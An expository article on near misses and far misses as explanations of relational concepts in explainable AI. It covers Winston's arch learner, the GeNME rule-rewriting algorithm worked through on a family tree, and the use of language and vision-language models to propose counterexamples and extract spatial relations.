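# Near and Far Counterexamples as Explanations of Relational Concepts

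## Relational concepts and the cases that fail them

A relational concept is one whose membership depends on how things relate to one another, not only on their individual properties. The standard example in artificial intelligence is the arch, which researchers using building blocks define as two pillars that do not touch and a block that rests on both. The blocks form an arch because of how they are arranged. When a computer system has learned such a concept, people may need an explanation of why it classified a case as it did, and one way to give one is to show a case that fits the concept beside one that does not. Methods for finding the cases that do not fit belong to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the decisions of learned models understandable to people.

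Pushing an arch's pillars together until they touch, with the block still on top, leaves a structure that is no longer an arch, though almost nothing else has changed. A tower of single blocks is not an arch either, but it has little in common with one. Someone who had never heard of arches would learn from the touching pillars that the gap matters, because only the gap changed. They would learn from the tower only that something is wrong with it. The tower has no gap and no second pillar, and its top block rests on one thing instead of two, so any of these could be the reason.

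The sound arch is the *reference case*, the member of the concept that the explanation is about. A *counterexample* is a case outside the concept that is contrasted with the reference case. The arrangement with touching pillars is a *near miss*, a counterexample that shares most of its structure with the reference case. The tower is a *far miss*, a counterexample that shares little of it. Nearness comes in degrees and each method measures it differently, so no general line separates near misses from far misses.

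### Attributes and relations

An attribute concept is one that a learner can check by looking at a single thing's properties. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) gives the example of predicting who is happy from people's jobs and whether they enjoy lego. Each person is one row of a table. The rule that fits the data is that lego builders who enjoy lego are happy, and it can be checked one row at a time. A counterexample is a row with a different entry, such as the row for Bob, who builds lego for a living, does not enjoy it and is not happy.

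"Grandfather," by contrast, depends on how people are related. Ian is Kate's grandfather because he is the father of Tom, who is Kate's father, and Tom appears neither among Ian's own properties nor among Kate's. One could add a column to the table for every possible connection, but the table soon becomes too large to manage. Cropper and Dumančić point out that a table needs *n*³ features to hold the relation "A plus B equals C" over *n* numbers, while a logical rule takes one line.

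"Is an arch" is a relational concept in the sense used here, because relations among the blocks in a structure make it an arch. Logicians often call a predicate with one argument an attribute and a predicate with more than one a relation. Under that definition "is an arch" is an attribute, since it applies to one structure. The number of arguments a predicate takes therefore does not quite settle whether the concept is relational.

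### Foils and counterfactuals

A *contrastive explanation* answers the question "why this rather than that?" by stating the difference between the two. The philosopher Peter Lipton called the "this" the *fact* and the "that" the *foil*. Miller (2017) brought the terms into computer science in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of social-science research on how people explain things. In one of Miller's examples, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed. The same answer is useless if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well.

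So what counts as an answer depends on the foil. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) adds that one fact can have several foils, and that the causes that explain it against one foil will not generally explain it against another. In the family, two questions about why Ian is a grandfather need different answers. If we ask why Ian, and not Tom's mother Jodie, is the grandfather of Kate, the answer is that Ian is male. If we ask why Ian is the grandfather of Tom's son Mat, and not Mat the grandfather of Ian, the answer is that Ian is the parent of Mat's parent, while Mat is the child of Ian's child.

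Contrast also reduces what an explanation has to include. In a later paper, *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), Miller considers a picture of a bird and the question why it is not a magpie. An answer that lists beak, feathers, wings and feet is poor, because magpies have all of these. A good answer mentions only the magpie's white colouring and larger wingspan. Lipton asked that fact and foil share a largely similar history so that the differences stand out, which is close to asking for a near miss.

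A machine cannot observe which foil a person has in mind. Most methods use as the foil the closest alternative outcome that would change the model's decision. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) instead uses a separate model to produce a foil that reflects the person's thinking. What is near for the machine may well differ from what is near for the person.

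Near misses are easy to confuse with counterfactuals. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the case that would have altered the outcome. In the usual example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 and explains that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. Nobody with that income and otherwise the same circumstances needs to exist. Jodie, by contrast, is an actual member of the family. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming Based on a Near Miss Approach* (Rabold, Siebers and Schmid, 2021) makes this a requirement by restricting near misses to individuals already on record. A counterfactual can therefore be as close to the reference case as one likes, but it may describe something that could not occur. Near misses avoid that risk, but they can be used only when the domain contains one.

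### The rule for grandfather

The methods in this field mostly work on logical rules, and the family tree that Rabold and colleagues use is small enough to show all the notation needed. It has ten people in it. A *fact* is a plain statement about particular things, such as `male(ian)`, or `parent(ian, tom)`, which reads "Ian is a parent of Tom". A *rule* states what follows from what:

`grandfather(A, B) ← male(A), parent(A, C), parent(C, B)`

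The arrow means "if" and the commas mean "and". The *head* of the rule is to the left of the arrow and the *body* is to the right. Capital letters are *variables*, which can stand for anybody, while lower-case names stand for particular people. Under this rule, A is a grandfather of B if A is male, A is a parent of some C, and C is a parent of B.

A *substitution* assigns particular things to the variables. With ian for A, kate for B and tom for C, the body becomes `male(ian)`, `parent(ian, tom)`, `parent(tom, kate)`. All three are facts, so the head, `grandfather(ian, kate)`, is true. The filled-in rule is a kind of explanation, since it lists the people and links that make Ian a grandfather. No substitution makes the body true for Jodie and Kate, because `male(jodie)` is not among the facts. Logic programs usually assume that anything that does not follow from the facts and rules is false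 (the closed-world assumption), so Jodie and Kate are a counterexample.

*Inductive logic programming* (ILP) is machine learning that produces such rules. It takes in three things. One is *background knowledge*, here the 22 facts that give each person's sex and record who is a parent of whom. The others are a set of positive examples of the target concept and a set of negative ones. What comes out is a hypothesis, meaning one or more rules. Write *B* for the background knowledge, *H* for the hypothesis, *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ for the positive and negative examples, and ⊨ for "logically entails". The hypothesis should then satisfy two conditions:

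- *B* ∪ *H* ⊨ *e* for every *e* in *E*⁺ (the hypothesis is *complete*)
- *B* ∪ *H* ⊭ *e* for every *e* in *E*⁻ (the hypothesis is *consistent*)

*A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) still defines the task this way, although it trains a neural network to induce rules in new domains without retraining. When the data are noisy, most systems instead try to cover as many positive examples and as few negative ones as they can.

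The choice of negative examples can change which rule fits. Among the examples that Rabold and colleagues list for this family, the positives for grandfather are Ian with Kate and Alan with Mat, and the negatives are Alan with Tom and Jodie with Mat. Without Jodie and Mat, a shorter rule, that a grandfather is any parent of a parent, would fit the remaining examples, since Alan is not the parent of a parent of Tom. The shorter rule fails when Jodie and Mat are included because it would make Jodie a grandfather. She is Mat's grandmother, a near miss that makes the condition `male(A)` necessary.

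### Winston's learner

The idea that a well-chosen counterexample can teach a machine one condition at a time is older than ILP. It goes back to Winston's (1970) doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, which Marvin Minsky advised. In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky and Papert (1971) presented Winston's program as an answer to learners that only adjust numerical weights, which they complained could not even describe "a circle inside a square".

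Winston's program turned each scene of blocks into a network of objects and relations, such as support and contact. The network recorded only relative positions, so two arches that looked quite different could have the same description. Minsky and Papert take the program through four scenes:

1. The teacher presents an arch and names it. The program stores the network.
2. The teacher presents the same blocks with the pillars touching. The program finds that the stored arch is the closest match and tentatively classifies the scene as an arch. It also works out a description of the difference. When the teacher says that this is not an arch, the program attaches a "rejection pointer" to the contact relation: from now on, pillars in contact rule an arch out.
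3. The teacher presents a scene without the support relations and says that this is not an arch either. The program adds an "enforcement pointer", which makes support compulsory.
4. The teacher presents an arch with a wedge on top and accepts it. The program looks for the smallest class it knows that includes both bricks and wedges, finds "prism", and loosens the description of the top block accordingly.

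The final concept is a prism-shaped body resting on two upright blocks that do not touch. In a lecture at MIT forty years later, Winston said that, in general, positive examples always widen a concept and near misses always narrow it (*Lecture 15*). The program could draw a definite conclusion from each scene because each differed from the current model in only one kind of way. If the teacher had shown it a tower, the program would have found several differences and had no good way to tell which mattered.

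This demands a lot of the teacher. McLure, Friedman and Forbus (2015), in *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses*, note that Winston's teacher had to know how the program represented the concept internally and had to label the near misses as such. The program also kept one description per concept, so it could not learn a concept with alternative forms, and Winston tested it only on blocks. The paper's learner, ALIGN, does not need hand-picked cases. It searches its stored training examples for very similar pairs with different labels. Relations found only in the positive case become candidate requirements, and those found only in the negative case become candidate prohibitions.

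McLure and colleagues ran the same program with and without its near-miss component, which is a fairer test than Winston's demonstration. On 44 sketches of objects such as arches, bridges and triangles, the program was right 55% of the time without near misses, and near misses improved on that by 7%. On 60 map regions, such as isthmuses and straits, near misses raised the best accuracy from 62% to 77%. Both data sets are small, and the map figures use whichever similarity threshold gave each version its highest accuracy. Still, the evidence that near misses help a *machine* learn a relational concept is reasonably good.

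### From teaching a machine to explaining to a person

Half a century after Winston's thesis, Rabold and colleagues reversed the roles of teacher and learner. In their setting, the system has already learned the concept by ILP, and a person needs to understand it. They propose that near misses work for explaining as well as for learning, so the system should show them to the person. For example, a person who is told that Ian is Kate's grandfather is also shown that Jodie is not, because she is not male. Their algorithm, GeNME, finds near misses by rewriting the learned rule.

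This analogy could fail. Winston's program had a fixed vocabulary of relations, and the teacher chose scenes with that vocabulary in mind, so the intended difference was the only one the program could find. A person who sees an arch with its pillars pushed together may notice that the pillars touch, but may also notice that the whole structure is narrower and conclude that arches have to be wide.

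Winston's lecture gives a reason to take the worry seriously. He says that a teacher needs to know what the student already knows and how the student learns. A student who slips on something learned long ago needs only a reminder, and a mistake that depends on material far ahead can wait. Only mistakes at the edge of the student's present knowledge call for an explanation. When the machine was the student, its designer could look up that edge. A machine that teaches a person cannot do this, and a counterexample that differs by one relation in the machine's description may strike the person as different in several ways, or as teaching something they already knew. Experiments on people are therefore needed to find out whether near misses help them, and ALIGN's scores have little bearing on that question.

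### Generating a counterexample or selecting one

Finzel, Kuhn and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining with Attribute-based and Relational Near Misses*, divide methods for obtaining counterexamples into *generation* and *selection*. Generation makes a small change to the case being explained so that it falls into another class, while selection searches the existing cases of the opposite class for the most similar one.

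Generating counterexamples requires someone to specify beforehand which changes are allowed. Finzel and colleagues describe a sketching tool by Hammond and Davis that produces near misses of a user's shapes, such as arrows and boxes, but depends heavily on predefined constraints. A system by Gurevich and colleagues applies a random sequence of up to ten "modification operators" to an image of an object that belongs to the concept. This is practical where the operators are easy to write down, for instance as functions over physical properties. Finzel and colleagues also count GeNME as generation because it modifies a rule, and someone has to specify which modifications make sense, such as swapping male for female. Unlike the other two systems, GeNME generates only the rule, and the people it returns are all already in the family tree.

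Finzel and colleagues had to explain why a video shows a face in pain and not in disgust. They chose selection because they could not be sure that a real face could produce an altered sequence of facial movements. Selection needs no operators and returns only real cases, but it does need labelled cases and a measure of similarity that suits them. An earlier selection method for images relied on geometric distances between lists of numbers, which do not apply to relational data. Selection is also limited to the cases in the records, so if a family tree contains no grandmothers, it cannot return one like Jodie, whatever the measure of similarity.

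## Generating counterexamples by rewriting a learned rule

GeNME replaces a condition in the learned rule with its opposite, searches the recorded individuals for any that satisfy the altered rule, and ranks them by their distance from the original case. The family tree example is small enough to work through in full by hand.

### Changing a condition

The algorithm takes three inputs: the positive example to explain, here `grandfather(ian, kate)`; a theory *T* containing the background facts and learned rules; and a set of rewriting filters, which the user writes.

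GeNME first works out why the example holds. Let *R* be the grandfather rule, and let *R*θ be the rule after applying the substitution θ = {A ↦ ian, B ↦ kate, C ↦ tom}. Rabold and colleagues call *R*θ a *local explanation* if its head is the example and its body follows from *T*. This example has only one local explanation, since Tom is the only person who links Ian and Kate. An example with several links would have several, and GeNME would process each in turn.

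The simplest way to alter the rule would be to negate a condition, so that `male(A)` becomes "A is not male". Rabold and colleagues consider this too vague for many domains. If blocks come in three sizes, for example, saying that a structure fails because its top block is "not large" leaves open whether that block is small or medium. So they have the person who models the domain specify pairs of opposites. In the family domain, these are `male` and `female`, and `parent` and `child`. The pairs are opposites in different senses, since everyone in the tree is either male or female, while `child` reverses the `parent` relation (X is a child of Y exactly when Y is a parent of X).

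A *rewriting filter* states which conditions of a rule may change from one relation to its opposite. It returns a set of sets. Each inner set is one permitted change, and all the conditions in it have to change together. For the grandfather rule:

- the filter `male ↦ female` returns {{male(A)}}
- the filter `parent ↦ child` returns {{parent(A, C), parent(C, B)}}

The `parent ↦ child` filter returns a single inner set with two members, because the two parent conditions form a chain from grandparent to grandchild and only make sense if they point the same way. Applying exactly one inner set gives a *minimally changed* rule, *R*′. "Minimal" therefore means whatever the user's filters make it mean, and it can cover a change to two conditions at once. With `male ↦ female`, the new rule is:

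`grandfather(A, B) ← female(A), parent(A, C), parent(C, B)`

The rewritten rule is a false claim about families, since its body describes a grandmother. The head stays the same because the aim is to find people who satisfy the altered body but are not grandfathers, and the altered condition explains why they are not.

### Candidates, degree and the search

A *near miss candidate* is any statement that uses the same predicate as the example and does not follow from *T*. Ten people form 100 ordered pairs, including each person paired with themselves. Four of these are grandfather pairs (Ian and Alan, each with Kate and Mat), so 96 candidates remain.

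A *near miss explanation* is the altered rule with a new substitution θ′, written *R*′θ′, that meets two conditions:

- *T* ⊨ body(*R*′θ′), so the people named really do satisfy the altered conditions
- *T* ⊭ head(*R*′θ′), so the concept does not apply to them

The new substitution θ′ must differ from the old one, θ, because otherwise the head would again be `grandfather(ian, kate)`, which is true. The *degree* of the near miss is the number of variables that θ′ maps to a different person than θ does, written |θ ∖ θ′|. A low degree means the miss is near, and a high degree means it is far.

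GeNME then proceeds as follows:

1. It lists all the candidates.
2. For each local explanation, it builds every altered rule that the filters permit.
3. For each altered rule and each candidate, it tries the substitutions that differ from θ in one variable, then those that differ in two, and so on. It keeps any whose head is the candidate and whose body is true.
4. As soon as some degree yields a result, it stops and moves on to the next candidate.
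5. It returns everything it has kept, sorted by degree.

The algorithm cannot return a real grandfather, because step 1 removes them all. It stops at the first success, so each candidate gets the lowest degree possible under a given altered rule.

### Ian and Kate by hand

The tree has two grandmothers, Jodie (through Tom) and Lynn (through Charlie), and both have the same grandchildren, Kate and Mat. Replacing `male` with `female` therefore produces four near misses. Replacing both parent conditions with `child` gives a rule for a male child of a child of B. Mat is the only male grandchild, so he appears in all four results, once with each grandparent.

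| Change | Near miss | A | B | C | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (reference case) | – | ian | kate | tom | – |
| `male ↦ female` | Jodie, Kate | jodie | kate | tom | 1 |
| `male ↦ female` | Jodie, Mat | jodie | mat | tom | 2 |
| `male ↦ female` | Lynn, Kate | lynn | kate | charlie | 2 |
| `male ↦ female` | Lynn, Mat | lynn | mat | charlie | 3 |
| `parent ↦ child` | Mat, Ian | mat | ian | tom | 2 |
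| `parent ↦ child` | Mat, Jodie | mat | jodie | tom | 2 |
| `parent ↦ child` | Mat, Alan | mat | alan | charlie | 3 |
| `parent ↦ child` | Mat, Lynn | mat | lynn | charlie | 3 |

That makes 8 of the 96 candidates, or 8.3%, which matches the counts Rabold and colleagues report. Only Jodie and Kate are at degree 1.

Below the top rank, the ordering is harder to defend. Jodie fails to be Mat's grandfather for the same reason she fails to be Kate's, yet that pair has degree 2 because Mat has taken Kate's place. Mat and Ian also have degree 2, although their whole line of descent runs the wrong way. Degree measures how many of the original people are still in their places, not how much of the concept the new case violates. This has some merit, because a listener can compare two cases more easily when most of the people stay in place. But a user who wants the case that violates the fewest conditions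 cannot rely on degree to find it.

The problem is clearer in a second run, in which Rabold and colleagues had GeNME explain why Becky is Jodie's daughter, using the rule that a daughter is a female child. It found 10 near misses among 92 candidates. The only one at degree 1 was Tom, Jodie's son, who is a very good near miss. Six others came from replacing `child` with `parent`, and all six had degree 2. One was Jodie as the mother of Becky, which swaps the roles of the original pair. Another was Charlie as the mother of Kate, neither of whom is in the original pair. Degree compares the substitutions one variable at a time, so swapping two people counts the same as replacing both.

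### The cost of the search

Each of the three variables in the grandfather rule can stand for any of ten people, so for each variable there are nine alternatives to the original person. To change *d* variables, the algorithm chooses which *d* to change and then tries nine alternatives for each:

Σ (from *d* = 1 to 3) C(3, *d*) · 9^*d* = 3·9 + 3·81 + 1·729 = 27 + 243 + 729 = 999

Here C(3, *d*) is the number of ways to choose *d* variables out of three. The total, 10³ − 1, counts every possible substitution except the original. In general, a rule with *v* variables in a domain of *n* individuals has *n*^*v* − 1 such substitutions.

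The published version of GeNME repeats this search for each candidate. Each of the two altered rules succeeds for 4 candidates and fails for 92, and each failure requires trying all 999 substitutions. Finding eight near misses in a family of ten therefore takes more than 183,000 attempts.

Rabold and colleagues blame the algorithm's unsophisticated filtering and propose several ways to reduce the computation. The largest reduction comes from fixing A and B, which the candidate already determines. To check whether Lynn and Mat are a near miss, the algorithm then only has to vary C, which takes ten substitutions instead of 999. The whole family run then takes at most 1,920 substitutions. An implementation can also compare the head with the candidate before testing the body, the step that takes the most computation. The user can require certain individuals in the local explanation to stay unchanged,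 and can omit filters for relations that never occur in the theory.

These savings remove repeated work, but the number of substitutions still grows rapidly with the number of people. With 1,000 people, there are about a million candidates and 1,000 choices of C for each, or a billion substitutions per altered rule. Rabold and colleagues concede that checking every candidate is not feasible in a domain with many individuals. They suggest considering only candidates close to the example, perhaps by measuring similarity in the network of individuals and relations. An implementation could also treat the altered body as a database query and follow the recorded links instead of guessing names and testing them. The family tree has only twelve parent facts, and following them from each woman leads directly to the four grandmother pairs.

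### Files that a user could delete

The family example is a friendly one, because only a few candidates satisfy either altered rule. Rabold and colleagues also tried GeNME on a randomly generated file system, where the concept was "irrelevant", meaning that the user could delete the file. They assumed this rule:

`irrelevant(F) ← in_same_folder(F, G), media_type(M, F), media_type(M, G), older(F, G)`

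A file F is irrelevant if the same folder contains a newer file G of the same type M. The filters let `older` become `newer` and vice versa. Rabold and colleagues had GeNME explain two irrelevant files. Each run had 80 candidates, of which 68 (85%) qualified as near misses. For one file, 1 near miss had degree 1, 19 had degree 2 and 48 had degree 3. For the other, the counts were 1, 8 and 59.

A file escapes deletion only if it is the newest of its type in its folder. The altered rule requires a file to be newer than some other file of its type in its folder. The newest file meets this requirement unless it is the only one of its type there. Nearly every file that escapes deletion is therefore a near miss in this example, so the choice of counterexample depends mostly on the ranking.

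GeNME works well at degree 1, where it may change F but has to keep the comparison file G and the type M. The new file must therefore be relevant, be in the same folder and have the same type, and only the newest file of that type in the folder fits. The resulting explanation, which a user can check quickly, is that this image is irrelevant, while that one is relevant because it is newer.

Lower in the ranking, the order depends on how the rule is written. The newest image in a different folder has degree 2, since F and G change while M stays the same. The newest text document in the same folder has degree 3, since M changes as well. The rule has a variable for the type but not for the folder, so only a change of type adds to the degree. If the rule also had a variable for the folder, both cases would have degree 3, even though the concept and the files would be the same.

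### Choosing filters

A user of GeNME decides which opposites to declare, whether a filter changes one occurrence of a relation or all of them, and which individuals stay fixed. The family tree example shows what happens when these choices go wrong.

Suppose the user had let both parent conditions become "is not a parent of". The altered rule would then require a male A and some C such that A is not C's parent and C is not B's parent. Such a C exists for every male in the tree and every possible B, so all 40 pairs with a male in first place would satisfy the rule. Of these, 36 are not grandfather pairs and would be near misses, compared with 4 using `child`. 34 of the 36 would tie at degree 2, so Alan and Ian, whose only connection is that they share grandchildren, would rank level with Kate and her father. This is the same problem as with "not large", and ranking by degree does not fix it.

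Changing only one occurrence where the domain requires changing two has stranger effects. If only the second parent condition becomes `child`, the rule describes a male parent of a child of B. Ian satisfies this with himself as B, because he is the parent of Tom and Tom is his child. GeNME would report that Ian is not his own grandfather, at degree 1, the same degree as Jodie. This is true and passes every logical check, but it explains nothing. If only the first parent condition changes, Mat becomes a near miss for Kate's grandfather at degree 1. This contrast is at least sensible, because Mat is Kate's brother.

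When an explanation is meant to reveal what the system has learned, and not only to teach a correct concept, a filter based on the user's own understanding can also hide the errors the user needs to find. Suppose the training examples had contained only grandfathers on the father's side, and ILP had learned a rule with the extra condition `male(C)`. A careful user might allow only `male(A)` to change, reasoning that the sex of the person in the middle has nothing to do with being a grandfather. GeNME would return Jodie as before, and nothing would seem wrong. If the filter also let `male(C)` change, GeNME would return Alan and Kate, with the explanation that Alan is not Kate's grandfather because Charlie is female. Anybody who knows what a grandfather is would see from this that the system had learned the wrong rule.

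Fixing an individual specifies the foil. With Kate fixed, the question becomes why Ian rather than somebody else is her grandfather, and the only near misses left are Jodie and Lynn. With Ian fixed, GeNME returns nothing, because he is not female and has no recorded parents.

An empty result like this is one sign of a bad choice. Besides a fixed individual, the cause may be a filter for a relation that the rule does not contain, such as `female ↦ male` for grandfathers, or an opposite that the background knowledge does not define. The other sign is that nearly everything qualifies. That is tolerable if only one or two cases have the lowest degree, as with the files. If dozens share it, as with "is not a parent of", the user needs a more specific opposite.

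### Earlier generators

Programs were generating near misses fifteen years before GeNME, for a different purpose. *Interactive Learning of Structural Shape Descriptions from Automatically Generated Near-miss Examples* (Hammond and Davis, 2006) aimed to help developers who write shape descriptions for sketching software. These descriptions often contain mistakes. In one example, a developer describes a square as having horizontal and vertical sides, with opposite sides of equal length, but forgets to require that the top and left sides be equal. The software would then accept any upright rectangle.

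Hammond and Davis's system draws its own test cases, because when they asked nine people to draw more examples, the people mostly repeated the same shape. The system starts from one hand-drawn example and a description that fits it, then negates one constraint at a time. For example, if a description of an arrow requires the two lines of the head to be perpendicular, the system draws an arrow whose head lines are not perpendicular and asks the developer whether it is still an arrow. The developer says yes, so the system removes the constraint. When the system draws the head detached from the shaft, the developer says no, so the constraint that they must be connected stays. To find missing constraints, the system adds the negation of each plausible one to the description and asks the developer about the resulting drawing. It limits these tests to *n*² for a shape with *n* parts.

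Hammond and Davis could only generate *suspected* near misses and ask a person to classify them. The questioning runs the other way in GeNME, which already has a rule that determines which cases are counterexamples.

Vague negation was also a problem for their system. "Not equal in length" includes differences too small to see, so they hand-coded a threshold that required one line to be at least 1.5 times as long as the other. They set similar margins for other constraints, such as 20 pixels for two shapes that should not line up. Like a named opposite, each threshold replaces a vague negation with something a person can recognise.

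To draw a shape, the system turns the description into equations and passes them to a numerical solver. The solver sometimes fails, either because no such shape exists or because the equations are too hard. The system cannot distinguish the two cases, so it skips the test. GeNME does not have this problem because all of its individuals already exist. Hammond and Davis tested their method only on shapes made of lines and circles, and they give worked examples but do not measure how often the final descriptions are right.

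The image system of Gurevich and colleagues, which Finzel and colleagues also class as a generator, alters the object itself through a series of small operations. Its designers first considered altering the list of features given to the learning program, but found that this causes problems in some domains. They wanted to give a learner useful negative examples of things such as chairs, so they scored each altered object by how much the learner would gain from it. There is no such score for a person who needs an explanation, and GeNME uses degree instead.

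### Language models that propose and logic engines that check

Writing the filters is the part of GeNME that takes human effort, but a language model could probably do it, since it can easily supply opposites such as "female" for "male" or "newer" for "older". In the closest recent systems, a language model proposes something and a logic engine checks it. None of them proposes opposites to explain a learned concept, but two generate counterexamples.

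In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-5 write positive and negative cases for requirements stated in plain English. The cases are written in Alloy, a language for describing which structures a system allows, and Alloy's analyser checks them. They prompted GPT-5 for cases that violate one requirement while satisfying all the earlier ones, which pushes it somewhat towards near misses. Cunha and Macedo found GPT-5 "already quite effective" at producing valid cases of both kinds, and the cases caught many of the wrong specifications students had written.

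One of their examples concerns the requirement that only students can be enrolled in courses. GPT-5's positive case has one student enrolled in one course. Its negative case has two people and two courses, with a non-student professor enrolled in both. Many students write a faulty specification that forbids any professor from being enrolled, which is wrong because a professor may also be a student. This specification accepts the positive case and rejects the negative one, so neither case exposes the fault. A nearer counterexample would expose it by changing only one thing in the positive case, making the enrolled person neither a student nor a professor. The requirement rules this out, but the faulty specification allows it. GPT-5's negative case was a correct counterexample, but it changed too much at once to distinguish the requirement from the faulty specification.

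Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, trained a language model to find mathematical counterexamples and prove them in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. They created many practice problems by deleting a hypothesis from true theorems. If *H*₁ and *H*₂ together imply *C*, then deleting *H*₁ leaves the problem of finding an *x* that satisfies *H*₂ but not *C*. Any such *x* must also violate *H*₁, or the original theorem would be false. The model receives a partial reward for proving that its *x* violates *H*₁ and the main reward for the full counterexample.

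This procedure needs no named opposites, but they still help GeNME when a condition can fail in more than one way. Deleting `male(A)` from the grandfather rule and keeping the pairs that satisfy the rest but are not grandfather pairs gives the same four grandmother pairs as before, because there is only one way to fail that condition. Deleting `parent(A, C)` instead allows any male to be paired with anyone who has a recorded parent, which gives 20 pairs after removing the true ones. A named opposite for `parent` narrows these results a good deal.

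Li and colleagues produced about 575,000 practice problems this way. Some have no solution, because a theorem can remain true without one of its hypotheses. A problem counts as solved only when Lean accepts a proof. On three new benchmarks, the trained model solved 47% to 74% more problems at the first attempt than the strongest existing model. This is good evidence that a language model can learn to find counterexamples from a checker's feedback. However, Lean checks only whether a counterexample is correct, so these results don't show whether a person would find it instructive.

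*ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division of labour to learning the rule. A language model proposes a rule, the logic system SWI-Prolog tests it on the examples, and the errors go back to the model. With each of three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), ALBI solved all 30 standard ILP problems, in 1.4 to 1.7 rounds on average. The learned rule that GeNME takes as input may therefore soon also come from a language model.

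Benterki and colleagues also devised a test that disguises the names of the relations, to see whether a model uses the structure of the data or merely recognises words like "grandfather". A model that proposed rewriting filters would depend much more on such names, because it would use them to recognise opposites. However, a logic engine could check part of the choice. In the family tree, everybody is exactly one of `male` and `female`, and `child` holds exactly where `parent` holds in reverse. The engine could confirm both properties from the facts before accepting the pair. It could also run GeNME with each proposed filter to count how many cases tie at the lowest degree.

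## Counterexamples for spatial concepts

Unlike the family tree and the file system, a scene does not come with its facts already recorded. Before a system can explain that a structure is not an arch because its pillars touch, something has to turn the blocks, drawing or photograph into statements such as "b and c touch". A mistake at this stage affects every explanation that depends on it.

### Getting relations out of a scene

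The simplest way to describe a structure is to write the facts by hand. Rabold and colleagues ran GeNME on six block structures described this way. The first, `struct1`, is an arch with a wedge-shaped roof, `a1`, and two brick pillars, `b` and `c`. Its facts include `supports(b, a1, struct1)`, which means that `b` supports `a1` in this structure, and `not_meets(b, c, struct1)`, which means that the pillars do not touch. Hand-written facts leave little room for misreading, but someone has to write a new list for every scene and decide beforehand which relations to include.

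Sketching software can do part of this work. McLure, Friedman and Forbus (2010), in *Combining progressive alignment and near-misses to learn concepts from sketches*, used a program called CogSketch to prepare examples for an early version of ALIGN. The user draws each object separately and picks a label for it from a menu, such as "block". CogSketch then computes the objects' relative positions and which of them touch, so it can find touching pillars by itself. It needs human help with relations such as support, because a drawing alone does not show whether one block supports another or merely touches it. The program suggests possible relations of this kind, and the user selects the true ones. In the 2010 experiment, the selections were always correct.

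Photographs are harder, because an image classifier does not usually keep a list of objects. A convolutional neural network, the standard kind for many years, passes the image through layers of filters that respond to visual patterns, and then outputs a label. One way to get relations out of such a network is to work backwards from the label:

1. Find the filters that contributed most to the decision, and where in the image each of them responded. Discard any whose contribution falls below a threshold.
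2. Draw an outline around each remaining region.
3. Compute relations between the outlines. For example, one region is left of another if its centre has the smaller horizontal coordinate.
4. Give these relations to an ILP system. The positive examples are the images that the network put in the class, and the negative examples are the images that it did not.

A person then names the regions by looking at several images in which the same filter responds. For a network that separates teapots from vases, a rule might be that an image shows a teapot if it has a spout to the right of a handle. The examples use the network's own labels, including its mistakes, so the rule describes how the network classifies images rather than what a teapot is.

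Changing `right_of` to `left_of` in the teapot rule describes the same teapot photographed from the other side, so the result is not a convincing counterexample. If the spout's contribution in an image falls below the threshold in step 1, the spout never reaches the ILP system, and the explanation will list it as missing even though it is visible.

### How well vision-language models tell opposites apart

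A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, could replace much of this machinery, because one can ask it whether one block is left of another. For near misses, it must be especially reliable at distinguishing opposites such as left and right, because a near miss may differ from the reference case in exactly one such relation.

In *GUI-PRIMITIVES*, Jahin and Parvez (2026) tested this with 994 instructions to click on something in a screenshot of a computer program. The instructions come in pairs that share a screenshot and a landmark, but one asks for, say, the button to the left of "Save" and the other for the button to the right. A model gains nothing by always clicking on the most prominent button, because it gets one instruction right and the other wrong.

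The best of 19 models, Claude Opus 4.7, clicked on the correct target 31% of the time. This score alone is a poor measure of how well models understand spatial relations, because on 60% to 92% of the items the click landed on neither of the two candidates. When a click did land on a candidate, it was the correct one about 90% of the time for left/right and above/below, but about 55% of the time for inside/outside and visible/hidden, which Jahin and Parvez could not distinguish from guessing. They could test the last two relations only on artificial screenshots, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the low scores may not hold for real images or for the best models of late 2026.

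Finding the objects was a large part of the difficulty. When Jahin and Parvez put numbered marks on the two candidates, GPT-5's score rose from 30% to 87%, but Claude Opus 4.7 gained only 9 points, which was not statistically significant. A system like CogSketch, in which the user has already outlined the objects, therefore avoids much of the problem for models like GPT-5.

Accuracy can also differ between "left of" and "right of". Among clicks that landed on a candidate, 97% were correct when the instruction said "left of" and 72% when it said "right of". *SpatialChain* (2026), another test of spatial reasoning, found a smaller difference in the opposite direction. Claude 4.6 was correct on 76% of "left of" items and 83% of "right of" items, with more than 300 items for each. It did better on "in front of", at 93%, possibly because the words alone often suggest which of two things is likely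 to be in front. A photograph of blocks offers no such clue, so the left and right figures better indicate how an extractor would handle an arch.

CLIP-type models, which convert images and captions into lists of numbers and measure how well the two match, are a poor choice for extracting left and right. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) compared captions that differed only in these two words and found that public models represented them almost identically, with cosine similarities between 0.972 and 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. The paper's explanation is that training never forces a model to separate two words that people use in nearly identical contexts. Training on images together with their left-right opposites did not fix this. Scores ranged from 47% to 53% over three runs, within the range the paper had set in advance as showing no effect. Earlier work with different data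 had achieved a modest gain, from 49% to 56% or 57%, so the failure may not be inevitable.

### What a misread relation does to an explanation

Suppose an extractor reports that two pillars touch when there is a narrow gap between them. If this happens in the arch that a person asks about, the rule no longer covers it and the system classifies it as not an arch. If it happens in another arch in the collection, that arch now satisfies the altered rule. GeNME may then present it as the nearest miss and explain that it is not an arch because its pillars touch, next to a picture that clearly shows a gap between them. Far misses are less vulnerable to this error, since a tower is still not an arch when the extractor gets one of its relations wrong.

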